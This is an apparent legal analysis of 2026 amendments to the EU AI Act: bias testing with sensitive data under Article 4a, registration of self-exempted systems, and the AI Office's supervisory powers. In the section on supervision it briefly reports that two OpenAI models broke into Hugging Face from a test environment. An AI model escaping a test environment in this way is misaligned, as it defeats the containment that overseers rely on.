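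- **(c) Controlled access.** Only authorised people bound by confidentiality can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- **(d) No outside access.** It does not transmit or transfer the data to other parties or let them have access in any other way.
- **(e) Deletion.** It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- **(f) Written reasons.** Its records of processing explain why using the data was strictly necessary and why other data could not achieve the same aim.

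The word "effectively" in condition (a) matters because some substitute nearly always exists. The city could guess ethnicity from postcodes, but those guesses can distort the measured gap too much to be effective. But where a national statistics office can supply group totals, as in the DUO audits, an organisation will find it hard to argue that it must collect sensitive data itself.

Condition (e) fits a one-off repair better than continuous monitoring. Bias can return when a provider updates its model or when a different group of people starts to apply. By then the organisation has deleted the data and must collect them again. If a test finds no bias, there is nothing to correct, so only the end of the retention period triggers deletion. Article 4a does not set the length of that period. Under the GDPR's general rule, organisations may keep personal data only as long as their purpose requires,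 which here should mean until they have completed and checked the analysis.

The conditions protect well against theft and careless handling, but less well against deliberate misuse, because the organisation itself records why it needs the data, decides who can access it and deletes it. An authority would normally learn that the conditions had been broken only through a complaint, a leak or an inspection.

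### The legal basis, the absence of a duty and the start date

Article 4a relies on the GDPR's exception for laws that serve a substantial public interest. In recital 9, the legislators declare that detecting and correcting bias is such an interest because it protects people from discrimination and other harm. An organisation that meets the conditions therefore does not need people's explicit consent.

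That solves the problem under Article 9, but Article 6 still requires a legal basis. A private company will probably have to rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the rights of the people concerned. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks and will normally need a task laid down in law. Although the legislators left out the "sufficiently serious" test, companies still face a similar one when they weigh their interests, because the more harm a bias could do, the more easily the interest in testing outweighs the intrusion.

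Article 4a also does not oblige anyone to provide their data. If the city asks applicants for their ethnicity, they can leave the question blank. The permission is therefore most useful to organisations that already hold sensitive data for another lawful purpose, such as a hospital with health records. Organisations without such data still face the problem of small and unrepresentative samples.

Paragraph 2 ends by stating that it "does not create any obligation" to detect and correct bias, which answers the two bodies' question about "may". Deployers and the providers of ordinary systems therefore have no duty to test under Article 4a, but providers of high-risk systems still have one under Article 10. Discrimination law also still applies, so an employer who rejects minority applicants without justification because of a biased tool cannot argue in its defence that testing was voluntary.

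The legislators had good reason not to make the duty general, because that would have forced thousands of organisations to collect sensitive data about people whom their systems barely affect. But the wider permission will reduce bias only as far as organisations choose to use it, and probably only the careful ones will.

They have been able to do so since the adopted law entered into force on 27 July 2026, because the legislators placed Article 4a in Chapter I of the AI Act, which already applied. Recital 9 is less clear about the date because it refers to the AI Act's "entry into application", which was generally 2 August 2026, but the six-day difference no longer matters.

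The choice of chapter had a larger effect, because leaving the permission in Article 10 would have delayed it until December 2027 at the earliest, along with the other high-risk rules. The legislators explain in the recital that they wanted providers to be able to find and correct bias before those rules start to apply.

### Whether the list of biases replaces the seriousness test

Under paragraph 2, deployers and the providers of ordinary systems may use sensitive data only for "possible biases that are likely to" affect health and safety, have a negative impact on fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The legislators added "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which describes a feedback loop. For example, if a city inspects mostly the applicants its tool flags, it will find most violations among them, and a tool trained on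 those findings will flag similar people again.

Under the wording, the bias need only be possible, but it must be likely to cause one of the listed harms if it exists. The city does not have to suspect its permit tool of bias before testing it, because a biased tool would probably harm people's rights. This answers one objection to the two bodies' threshold.

The list is an incomplete measure of seriousness, though, because it sorts biases by the type of harm, not the amount, and sets no minimum. A bias that gives some users slightly worse search results in a shopping app might have a small negative impact on a fundamental right. The two bodies seem to have seen the difference between type and amount, because they asked for the threshold in paragraph 11 and for the list separately in paragraph 13.

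Other parts of the law partly make up for the absence of the threshold proposed by the EDPB and EDPS. The word "exceptionally" indicates that processing sensitive data for bias testing should be rare, and proportionality under the GDPR requires the benefit to justify the intrusion. Recital 9 supports this reading, since its example concerns people who may lose access to public services. A data protection authority could rely on these provisions to object when a company collects sensitive data to investigate a trivial bias. The outcome would often be the same as under the proposed threshold, but companies would have to work it out from several provisions instead of one sentence. The advantage is that organisations with a plausible reason to test do not first have to meet an undefined threshold.

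### Four cases

The city's permit tool is the easiest case because it matches the example in recital 9. If the city bought the tool, it is a deployer and can use paragraph 2. Bias in the tool could keep people from running a business, so it is clearly on the list. The city should first ask whether a statistics office can supply group totals. If not, the city can ask a sample of applicants, tell them why, and keep their answers from the officials who decide on permits. Correcting the tool may be harder than testing it. The city can send the vendor its group totals, but condition (d) prevents it from sending the individual records the vendor would need to test a fix.

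An employer that wants to test a CV-screening tool it has bought is the deployer of a high-risk system. Article 10(5) would not have allowed the employer to use sensitive data for this test, but paragraph 2 does. The relevant bias is also clear, since EU law prohibits ethnic discrimination in hiring. Even if the vendor has tested the tool, the vendor's results may not hold for this employer's applicants, so a second test can still be strictly necessary.

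An employer may be too small for a bias test using sensitive data to be strictly necessary. Suppose it has 200 applicants, 20 of them from an ethnic minority, and the tool shortlists about 30%. The standard error on the minority's rate is then about 10 points, which gives a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The test would miss all but a very large gap, so it can hardly be strictly necessary for detecting bias. Several small employers could get a usable sample by pooling their records, but condition (d) is an obstacle because each employer is another party to the rest. The vendor, which may use sensitive data under paragraph 1, is in a better position to test than small employers are, if it can obtain representative data of its own.

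The missing "sufficiently serious" threshold would have made the case of a music recommender obvious. Suppose a streaming service wants to know its listeners' ethnicity or sexual orientation to check whether it recommends different songs to different groups. It almost certainly does, because tastes vary, but a listener who hears less jazz has not suffered discrimination in any ordinary sense. The service would struggle to name a listed harm, and a data protection authority should reject the plan.

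But some recommenders can cause harm. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which concern the EU's Digital Services Act for online platforms, do not rule out that showing someone particular content can count as an automated decision under the GDPR, notably when the consequences are serious. Musicians may also have more at stake than listeners. If the recommender gave artists from an ethnic minority less exposure than comparable artists, it could reduce their income. The service would then have a much stronger case for using data on the artists' ethnicity, and it would not need data on its listeners' ethnicity.

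Condition (d) bars other parties from accessing the data, which is an obstacle for a company that wants an outside auditor. The rule reduces the risk of theft or misuse, which grows with each copy of the data. But an independent audit is more credible than a company's report on itself, and few small firms have the expertise to test for bias on their own.

The AI Act does not define "other parties", so it is unclear whether the condition bars auditors. The GDPR's narrower term, "third party", excludes processors, which are firms that handle data on an organisation's behalf and under its instructions. If "other parties" means the same, the company can hire an auditor as a processor. One argument for this reading is that a total ban would also stop companies from storing the data with a cloud provider, as many do with all their records. The arguments against it are that the legislators could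 have used the GDPR's term but did not, and that "otherwise accessed" is a broad phrase.

Until an authority or court settles the point, the safest arrangement is for the auditor to design the test and write the code while the company runs it on its own machines. The auditor then sees only group totals large enough to be anonymous, but has to trust the company to use the right records.

### Supervision and guidance

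The EDPB and EDPS conclude in paragraph 16 that data protection authorities are "first and foremost" competent to supervise processing under Article 4a. The legislators did not write this into the article, but it follows from Article 2(7) of the AI Act, under which data protection law still applies to such processing and its usual authorities still enforce it.

For high-risk systems, the market surveillance authority will also have an interest, because it checks compliance with Article 10, which as amended requires the datasets behind these systems to meet the criteria of Article 4a(1). The two authorities could disagree, with one finding that a bias test included too few minority records to be adequate and the other finding that the provider had collected too many. This conflict is less likely outside the high-risk category, since the AI Act contains no comparable duty to test there.

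The joint guidelines on the GDPR and the AI Act that the Commission and the EDPB are preparing could address questions like these. In their joint opinion of January 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS expected the guidelines later that year. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*, reported in March that the work would not wait for the amended AI Act, and that the Commission planned a public consultation on a draft with practical examples. No draft had appeared by mid-June, but according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026), one could appear soon and the final version could follow by the end of the year. The delay at least gives the drafters the chance to work from the final text of Article 4a. They would help most by explaining who counts as an "other party" and which Article 6 basis a company should use.

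### The separate proposal to amend the GDPR

Alongside the AI Act amendments, the Commission proposed a second exception for sensitive data, in the GDPR. *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*, a set of conference slides, describes it as an exemption for "residual" sensitive data in the development and operation of AI. Such data can end up in a system even though the company may not want it, as when a language model is trained on web pages and millions of them mention someone's illness or religion. Article 4a instead deals with companies that deliberately seek out data on ethnicity or health to test for bias.

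Under the Commission's draft, the developer would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data and remove any that it found. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer could keep the data but would have to prevent them from appearing in the system's outputs or reaching third parties. This exception would not help with bias testing, because it covers only residual data, not data that a company collects on purpose.

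In Joint Opinion 2/2026, adopted in February, the EDPB and EDPS supported the aim of this exemption. They asked the legislators to limit it clearly to incidental and residual data and to require safeguards throughout the life of the AI system. They had taken a similar approach to Article 4a a few weeks earlier, accepting a new exception but wanting its limits written into the text.

The Commission also proposed a provision confirming that developers can rely on legitimate interests to process personal data for AI. The two bodies considered this unnecessary because the GDPR already allows it in suitable cases. The Council nevertheless included the idea in its negotiating position, announced on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that many AI providers already rely on legitimate interests for training, that lawyers dispute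 whether this is allowed, and that the new article would settle the dispute. The article could also help companies that test for bias by confirming the Article 6 basis they need in addition to Article 4a.

The Council rejected some of the Commission's other ideas. It kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Critics still consider the Council's position a serious weakening of the law. The privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), accuses the member states of "creating massive loopholes for AI". Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the position to cause controversy.

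None of these GDPR changes is law yet. Cornelißen reports that Parliament will probably adopt its position in February 2027 and then have to negotiate a common text with the Council. Until then, companies that want to test for bias have to combine Article 4a with the current GDPR.

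## Registering systems that providers say are not high-risk

The EDPB and EDPS opposed the Commission's plan to stop requiring providers to register systems that have an Annex III use but that they have assessed as not high-risk. The legislators kept the duty to register but removed the provider's explanation from the form.

### How a system leaves the high-risk category

To exempt a system under Article 6(3), its provider goes through five steps:

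1. It establishes whether the system's intended purpose is on the Annex III list. If not, the remaining steps do not apply.
2. It checks whether the system profiles people. A system that does so is always high-risk.
3. It shows that the system meets at least one of the four conditions in Article 6(3).
4. It writes down this assessment before release and gives it to national authorities if they ask (Article 6(4)).
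5. It registers itself and the system in the EU database, also before release (Article 49(2)).

Profiling, as in the GDPR, means the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, behaviour or performance at work. The four conditions describe tasks that should not materially influence a decision. Recital 53 of the Act gives examples of each.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Example |
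|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Sorting incoming documents into categories |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Polishing the language of a text that someone has drafted |
| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Checking whether a teacher's marks depart from that teacher's usual pattern |
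| (d) Preparatory task for an assessment | Indexing, searching or translating files |

Suppose a software firm sells employers two tools. A filing tool reads each document that applicants upload, identifies it as a CV, cover letter or certificate, and puts it in the right folder. A ranking tool compares the CVs with the job advert and ranks the applicants.

The ranking tool falls under Annex III. The filing tool is less obvious, but Annex III includes systems that analyse and filter job applications, so a careful provider would assume it covers this tool too.

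The ranking tool remains high-risk even though a recruiter makes the final decision, because it profiles applicants by using their personal data to predict how well each would do the job. The filing tool evaluates documents, not people, and the law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification treat sorting documents into predefined groups as a narrow procedural task. The provider can therefore exempt the filing tool once it has documented its reasons.

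According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, the draft guidelines allow an exemption for a system that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it. But if an update makes the tool show the "best matches" first, it begins to evaluate candidates, so the exemption should end and the provider would go from having almost no duties to having the full set.

Providers cannot avoid high-risk classification just by adding a disclaimer. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose depends on everything the provider publishes about it, including advertisements. If a chatbot's terms of service exclude recruitment but its sales brochure shows a manager using it to rank applicants, the chatbot is high-risk. A system is also high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost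 anything, particularly where high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

The conditions in Article 6(3) concern the system's role in a decision more than the harm a mistake could do. If the filing tool often mistook foreign diplomas for cover letters, recruiters might reject qualified people for incomplete paperwork. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) gives a more serious example in *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Asylum authorities can use AI to analyse an applicant's speech for clues to their country of origin. A provider might call this a preparatory task, but if the analysis is wrong and no official corrects it, the applicant could lose the protection they are entitled to.

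### The case for ending registration

The Commission argued for deleting the duty to register these systems because they pose no significant risk by definition, which makes the duty disproportionate. On this view, registration is also redundant, because providers would still have to document their assessment before release and show it to national authorities on request.

The savings would have been small. The EDPB and EDPS cite the Commission's own staff document, which estimated savings of €100 for each of at most 1,485 companies, or €148,500 a year. That is about 0.05% of even the lowest estimate for the whole package, €297 million. The €100 figure covers a few hours of work, which may be realistic for filling in a form but leaves little for a lawyer to check what the company will publish. Even if the true cost were ten times as high, the total would be about €1.5 million a year across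 the EU.

Companies' argument that registration burdens the wrong providers is stronger than their argument about cost. A firm has to register only if it accepts that its product is an AI system with an Annex III use. A less scrupulous competitor can decide that its product is ordinary software, or that its purpose is not on the list, and register nothing. The honest firm has to publish a legal argument that journalists, competitors and claimants' lawyers can challenge. This applies even to a harmless filing tool, while a dating app with far more influence on people's lives stays out of the database because dating is not in Annex III.

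One provider FRA interviewed, who works on recruitment systems, expected the Act's definition of AI to push people into saying that they only have "regression tools", which can be just as harmful. A registration duty adds slightly to that temptation, but the high-risk rules themselves are a far stronger reason to claim that a product is not AI, and dropping a €100 form would not change that. The database will be incomplete because of such claims, which is a reason for authorities to look beyond it but a weak reason to do without it.

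### The two bodies' reply

In paragraphs 17 to 21 of the joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS argue that registration lets the public see why a provider considers its system harmless and helps deployers check a product before they use it. They say it also lets authorities know about the system before release and discourages providers from claiming the exemption without proper thought. They consider the duty to register proportionate because an exempted system may still pose significant risks.

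Their point about authorities is the most convincing, because an authority can request an assessment only if it knows that the system exists. The Commission overlooks this when it argues that the assessment remains available on request. Without registration, an authority would have to rely on press reports, its own market research or complaints, which people rarely make about systems they don't know exist. Under Article 80 of the 2024 Act, a market surveillance authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the provider has wrongly exempted it, and the authority may use the database to decide what to check.

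The workload would be manageable. If each of the 1,485 companies registered one system, an official who spent five minutes on each entry could read them all in about three working weeks. Some companies will register several systems, but even a small authority could read every entry in one area, such as recruitment.

The two bodies overstate the importance of the timing, though. Providers must register a system before releasing it, but they don't have to wait for a reply, so they can start selling it the same day. An authority will usually learn of a new system at about the time it reaches the market, which is still much earlier than if it found out only after the first complaint.

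Registering these systems benefits the public, but mostly indirectly. A rejected job applicant seldom knows which software the employer used and cannot find out from the database, which lists products and providers, not the employers that use them. Public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems, but not of exempted ones. The database's likely readers are journalists, researchers, trade unions and campaign groups, who can compare entries and notice when two firms classify similar products differently.

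Under Article 49(4), systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, which are some of the most sensitive areas, go into a closed part of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Even in the 2024 text, providers of exempted systems in these areas did not have to state which condition they relied on, or why. The joint opinion does not mention this gap. Because of it, the argument from public scrutiny does not apply to a tool such as the one that analyses asylum seekers' speech.

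Deployers have two good reasons to check an exemption. First, if an authority later finds that a tool is high-risk, the employer using it may have to take on a deployer's duties at short notice or stop using the tool. Second, as the European Commission points out in its draft guidelines, anyone who changes the purpose of an exempted system so that it becomes high-risk can take on the duties of a provider. This could happen to an employer that configured the CV search tool to rank applicants, so the employer needs to know which limits the exemption depends on.

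A large employer can demand the vendor's full assessment before signing a contract. The database is more useful to a small employer, which may lack the bargaining power or not think to ask. But the vendor writes the entry and no authority approves it, so a buyer who mistakes registration for official approval would be worse off than one who never checked the database.

The EDPB and EDPS offer no evidence for their last claim, that deletion would encourage careless exemptions, but the way the Act punishes mistakes supports it. Under Article 80, a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the high-risk rules can be fined, but one that was only careless first gets time to correct the mistake. A careless exemption therefore carries little risk unless somebody notices it, and in the meantime the provider saves the considerable expense of high-risk compliance. Registration is a modest deterrent,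 because a competitor or journalist might read the entry, but there is hardly any other.

### Evidence that providers classify wrongly

The two bodies cite FRA's study to support their claim that providers interpret the exemption differently and may get it wrong. FRA published the study on 4 December 2025, two weeks after the Commission's proposal. According to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*, the study is based on 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The interviewees were providers, deployers and experts in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits.

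The researchers looked for AI systems that were likely to be high-risk, such as tools that rank job applicants, test children's reading, assess whether a report to the police is false, or predict how prisoners will behave. They asked people who build or use such systems how they would classify them. Some agreed that their system was high-risk, some disagreed, and others could not say. People who worked with the same system sometimes gave different answers.

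Several interviewees gave reasons that an inspector would probably reject. One thought a system was not high-risk because it used no personal data, and another because the company had taken measures against every risk. Neither is a condition in Article 6(3). The provider of a reading test for young children considered it a narrow procedural task because it was a small part of a larger system. Others pointed out that a person makes the final decision and can overrule the system.

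The Commission has since rejected the last two arguments, at least in their simple form, in its draft guidelines. *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the draft reads the conditions narrowly and rules out an exemption for parts of a larger system if their combined output materially influences a decision. Freshfields adds that only components that are truly separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose can stay outside the high-risk classification, and that this also applies to groups of AI agents that work together. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the draft, under which a provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The type of involvement can still help to show that the system's task is only procedural or preparatory.

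Two interviewees who were developing software for benefits offices, however, including tools to transcribe and summarise conversations with applicants, regarded it as high-risk because it would contribute to decisions. A less cautious provider might have called the summaries preparatory, and could be right if the software evaluates nobody and officials work from the full record. Uncertainty can therefore also lead companies to take on duties that do not apply to them.

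The study shows that wrong exemptions are likely, but not how common they will be. FRA interviewed a small, non-random sample between summer 2024 and early 2025, before there was any official guidance. The interviewees were giving opinions, not filing assessments for which their companies would be liable, and FRA did not rule on the correct classification of each system.

No later study can yet supply a real one, because the classification rules do not apply until December 2027 and providers have not made their final decisions. FRA notes that the European Parliament's legal service, civil society groups and academics had also questioned the exemption or the reliance on providers' own assessments. None of the providers or deployers FRA interviewed assessed risks to fundamental rights in a structured way, which supports these concerns. Most looked at data protection, technical performance and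 legal or business risks. A company that has never examined how its product could affect the right to asylum or education is poorly placed to certify that the risk is insignificant.

FRA also identified a use for registration that the joint opinion does not mention. The Commission can change the conditions in Article 6(3) without a new law, but to delete one it needs "concrete and reliable evidence" that the deletion is necessary to maintain the level of protection. FRA recommends that the Commission and national authorities collect such evidence partly from the registration databases, and that the Commission consider deleting a condition if providers interpret it too broadly or inconsistently. If the legislators had ended registration, the Commission would have kept this power but lost the most obvious source of evidence for using it.

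### The adopted compromise

The European Parliament and Council left Articles 6(3), 6(4) and 49(2) unchanged, so providers must still assess, document and register every system they exempt from the high-risk category. In recital 22, the legislators call registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", which is close to the EDPB and EDPS position. But they also shortened the list of information that providers must submit and keep up to date, deleting two of the nine points in Section B of Annex VIII to the 2024 Act.

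| Point | Information | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider's name and contact details | Kept |
| 2 | Details of anyone who submits the form for the provider | Kept |
| 3 | Details of the provider's authorised representative, if any | Kept |
| 4 | System's trade name and other identifying references | Kept |
| 5 | Description of the intended purpose | Kept |
| 6 | Condition or conditions in Article 6(3) on which the provider relies | Kept |
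| 7 | Short summary of the grounds for considering the system not high-risk | Deleted |
| 8 | Status, for example on the market, withdrawn or recalled | Kept |
| 9 | Member states where the system is or has been available | Deleted |

Deleting point 7 removes the information the EDPB and EDPS most wanted to keep public. Their first argument for registration, in paragraph 19, is that it lets people learn why a provider considers its system not high-risk. The public can now see which condition the provider has chosen, but not why the provider thinks it applies.

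The provider of the CV search tool, for example, might describe its purpose as "helping recruiters find relevant applications" and select the condition for preparatory tasks. Someone reading the entry could not tell whether the tool lists every CV that contains the search terms or puts the best candidates first, and the exemption depends on which it does. In a summary of the grounds, the provider would have had to address this point or leave an obvious gap. A detailed description of the purpose could also settle it, but a provider with a doubtful case has an incentive to keep the description vague.

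The legislators gained very little in return. A provider still has to write the full assessment, so a short summary would have taken perhaps an hour. If the whole form costs a company €100, as the Commission estimated, leaving out two of its nine points must save less than that, and less than €148,500 a year in total. A company might care more about not having to publish its legal reasoning, though a short summary need not have revealed any trade secrets.

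The case for deleting point 9 is stronger. A firm that sells software online may gain customers in new countries every month, and would have had to keep updating the list of countries where its system is available. But without that list, a national authority can no longer use the database to find the systems available in its own country. It has to check the provider's website or ask the provider. This somewhat weakens registration as an alert to authorities, which is the function the EDPB and EDPS defended best.

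That function otherwise remains. An authority can still learn that a system exists, who made it, what it is for and which condition the provider relies on, and can then request the full assessment. Deployers can still find out that a tool is exempt and ask the vendor why. Journalists and researchers lose the most, because they have no right to see the assessment. They can count how many providers rely on each condition, but they will find it hard to show that a particular provider has misused one.

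For police, migration and border systems, the closed part of the database never included points 6 and 7. With point 9 gone, authorities have only the provider's details and the system's name, purpose and status. The legislators seem to have overlooked that Article 49(4) still requires providers in these areas to submit point 9, which no longer exists.

### Start date, database and guidelines

In practice, providers will probably have to register systems they consider not high-risk from 2 December 2027, but the text is not entirely clear. The legislators postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act to that date for Annex III systems. The registration requirement is in Article 49, which is in Section 5 and still applies from the general start date of 2 August 2026. But a provider only has to register after concluding under Article 6(3) that its system is not high-risk, and Article 6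 is in Section 1, which is postponed.

The later date makes more sense for the duty to register. The postponement covers only systems "classified as high-risk", so it could be read strictly to exclude systems that providers have exempted themselves, which would mean the duty already applies to them. But providers of harmless tools would then have to claim an exemption from rules that do not yet bind providers of dangerous ones. A sentence in the final guidelines confirming the later date would be welcome.

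Article 71 of the Act requires the Commission to set up and maintain the database, which FRA still described as "upcoming" in December 2025. Even after it opens, it can show little about how providers use the exemption until they have to register. Systems already on sale by then may also be missing, because Article 49(2) requires registration before a system is placed on the market and sets no separate deadline for older products.

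The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for issuing the guidelines, and published only a draft, on 19 May. *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In the meantime, a provider in doubt can ask the Commission's AI Act service desk or a market surveillance authority.

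## Who supervises AI systems that process personal data

The Commission's proposal reorganised enforcement of the AI Act but did not change data protection law or who enforces it. The EDPB and EDPS accepted much of the reorganisation, but wanted guarantees that data protection authorities would keep their independence and their access to companies' information, and would take part in the new EU-level sandboxes. The legislators met several of these requests but did not give the EDPB either of the two new roles it had asked for.

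### Why independence matters

The GDPR spells out the independence that Article 8(3) of the EU Charter requires of data protection authorities. Their members may not take instructions from anyone, and each authority must have its own budget and choose its own staff. The EU's Court of Justice enforces this strictly. In 2010, in a case brought by the Commission, it ruled against Germany because state governments could oversee the authorities that supervised data processing by private companies. The risk that an authority might adjust its decisions to please its political superiors was enough, and the Commission did not have to prove that any government had interfered.

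The AI Office would fail this test, because it is legally the Commission. The Commission is independent of national governments, but it is a political body with its own plans for AI. In the proposal, it wrote of strengthening Europe's position as "the AI continent". An official who found that a popular chatbot broke the GDPR would be working for an institution that wants European businesses to use more AI.

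This does not disqualify the Office from enforcing the AI Act, because Article 8(3) of the Charter covers only data protection rules. The AI Act sets a lower standard for its national enforcers, which must act independently and impartially but can belong to a ministry. But the Charter prevents the Office from replacing a data protection authority in deciding whether a company complies with the GDPR. The two jobs are harder to separate when the same fact, such as which data a company used to train its system, matters under both laws and only one authority has the evidence.

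### The AI Office's exclusive powers

Under Article 75 of the 2024 Act, the AI Office could supervise an AI system if its provider had also developed the general-purpose model behind it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models, is an example. The Commission proposed to make the Office the only AI Act supervisor of such systems and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU).

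| | 2024 Act | Proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| System built on the provider's own model | AI Office can supervise | AI Office alone | AI Office alone, even if another company in the same group built the model |
| AI in very large platforms and search engines | No special rule | AI Office alone | AI Office alone |
| Exceptions for systems built on the provider's own model | None | Annex I products | Annex I products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and systems provided by police, border authorities or financial institutions |
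| Deployers outside the provider's group | No special rule | No special rule | National authorities |
| Details of the Office's enforcement powers | Those of a market surveillance authority | Left to a later Commission act | Articles 75a to 75d |

In the financial statement attached to the proposal, the Commission argued that centralising supervision would let a company deal with one regulator instead of many and would prevent national authorities from reaching conflicting decisions about the same product. The AI Office already evaluates general-purpose models, so it could examine a chatbot together with the model behind it. National authorities, which struggle to recruit specialists, could concentrate on other systems.

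*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, warns that dividing supervision among so many authorities may fragment regulation. Countries divide the work by sector, so no chatbot would face all 2,000, but even one authority per country would mean 27 investigations of the same software. Few countries could hire enough people to examine a large language model properly, and there is little point in each of them trying.

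The EDPB and EDPS agreed in paragraph 33 of the joint opinion that central supervision has benefits. However, they objected that national authorities might be unable to start a case if the AI Office had not acted or did not want to. The Commission's proposed duty for authorities to cooperate would not have helped a national authority that wanted an investigation when the Office did not.

Suppose a chatbot tells users that they are talking to an AI, as the Act requires, except in its Estonian version. The Estonian authority would notice quickly and care a great deal. An office responsible for the whole EU might reasonably give the problem low priority, and under the proposal nobody else could have enforced the rule against the provider.

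The GDPR also gives one authority the lead in cross-border cases, but the others can object to its draft decision and take the dispute to the EDPB. In an emergency, they can act alone on their own territory for up to three months. The Commission's proposal for Article 75 has no comparable safeguards.

There were also practical reasons to doubt that the Office would always act. The Commission estimated that the new tasks would need 53 full-time posts, and that it could fill 15 of them by moving existing staff. Stan (2026) reported in July that the evaluation unit had 36 staff, in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That month OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. According to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through Parliament, complained that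 the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Office did not gain its enforcement powers over such models until 2 August, so the incident is weak evidence that the Office is passive, but it shows how much the Office depends on others for information.

### The right to a reasoned reply

The European Parliament and Council responded to this concern with a new Article 75(2a). A market surveillance authority that has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect an infringement can ask the AI Office to assess it. The authority must name the company, describe the facts and identify the rules the company may have broken. The Office must take "utmost account" of the request and, within four months, either announce that it intends to use its powers or explain why it will not.

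The Office must now at least give reasons for a refusal, which a minister or a member of the European Parliament can challenge in public. But the national authority cannot override the refusal. The Office has four months to decide whether to act, and no deadline for finishing an investigation. In the Estonian example, users could wait four months before the Office declines to act because it has other priorities.

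Requests must go through each country's single point of contact, which must be a market surveillance authority (European Commission, *Article 70*). It is the central contact for the AI Office and for authorities in other countries (Bundesnetzagentur, *Single Point of Contact*). Countries had to name one by 2 August 2025, but the Commission's list included only eight of 27 by March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). An authority in a country without a contact point cannot use the formal procedure.

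Article 75a(2) may still offer a less formal route, since it allows a market surveillance authority with "reason to suspect" an infringement to ask the Office to assess it. This provision sets a lower threshold and does not mention the contact point, but it also sets no deadline for a reply. The legislators do not explain why they included both routes.

A data protection authority can use neither route unless it is also a market surveillance authority. Otherwise, it would have to either persuade another agency to send the request or submit a complaint itself under Article 85, as any person can. Yicai reports that the Commission has opened an online tool for such complaints about systems that only the AI Office supervises.

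### The exceptions and the exchange of evidence

The EDPB and EDPS had also asked the legislators to define more clearly which general-purpose models trigger the AI Office's exclusive powers. The adopted law is clearer about systems than about models. It includes models built elsewhere in the same corporate group, so a company cannot escape the Office's supervision by putting its model in one subsidiary and its chatbot in another. But a firm that heavily retrains somebody else's model can become the provider of the new version, which could move its product from national supervision to the Office's. It is not always easy to tell when that happens.

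The exception for police and border authorities covers systems "provided by" those authorities. It has an effect only if they also built the underlying general-purpose model, because otherwise the AI Office has no exclusive power over the system. Few police forces train their own large models, so the exception is narrow. If a technology company builds a police tool on its own model, then on a literal reading the AI Office supervises the company, while national authorities supervise the police as deployer.

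That is awkward because the 2024 Act's requirements for independence are strictest for AI in law enforcement. *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) quotes Article 74(8), which requires countries to assign supervision of high-risk systems for law enforcement, border management and justice to their data protection authority or to a body that meets the same conditions of independence. The legislators may have intended to keep all police systems under such bodies, but the wording does not do this.

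The EDPB and EDPS also asked that the AI Office coordinate closely with data protection authorities when a system puts privacy at risk. The adopted Article 75(1d) requires the Office to consult, "where appropriate", the authorities involved in applying the AI Act. It does not name data protection authorities, many of which will have only a minor role in applying the Act.

Another difficulty is that Article 75a(8) allows information the Office collects under its investigative powers to be used "only for the purpose of this Regulation". If the Office inspected a company and found logs showing that its chatbot stored people's medical questions without protection, a data protection authority would want those logs as evidence of a GDPR breach. The authority could argue that it may use them because Article 77, which gives it access to AI Act documents, is part of "this Regulation". The company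 would argue that a GDPR investigation is a different purpose. It would be safer for the authority to demand the logs from the company under the GDPR, but it can do that only if it knows they exist.

### AI systems that EU institutions use

The EDPS supervises the AI systems of EU institutions under Article 74(9) of the AI Act. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* confirms that the EDPS can fine institutions that break the rules. The maximum fine is €1.5 million for a banned practice and €750,000 for most other infringements, far less than a company might have to pay.

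It would be odd for the AI Office to supervise the EU institutions' AI systems, because it is part of the Commission, the largest of those institutions, and the Commission would be supervising itself. The EDPS has shown it is willing to rule against the Commission. In March 2024, it found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 had broken data protection law.

The Commission's proposal excluded EU institutions' AI systems from the AI Office's supervision, but only in a recital. The EDPB and EDPS asked for the exclusion to be moved into Article 75, but the European Parliament and Council kept it in a recital, now number 31. Article 75 still makes the Office "exclusively competent" for certain systems without mentioning EU institutions.

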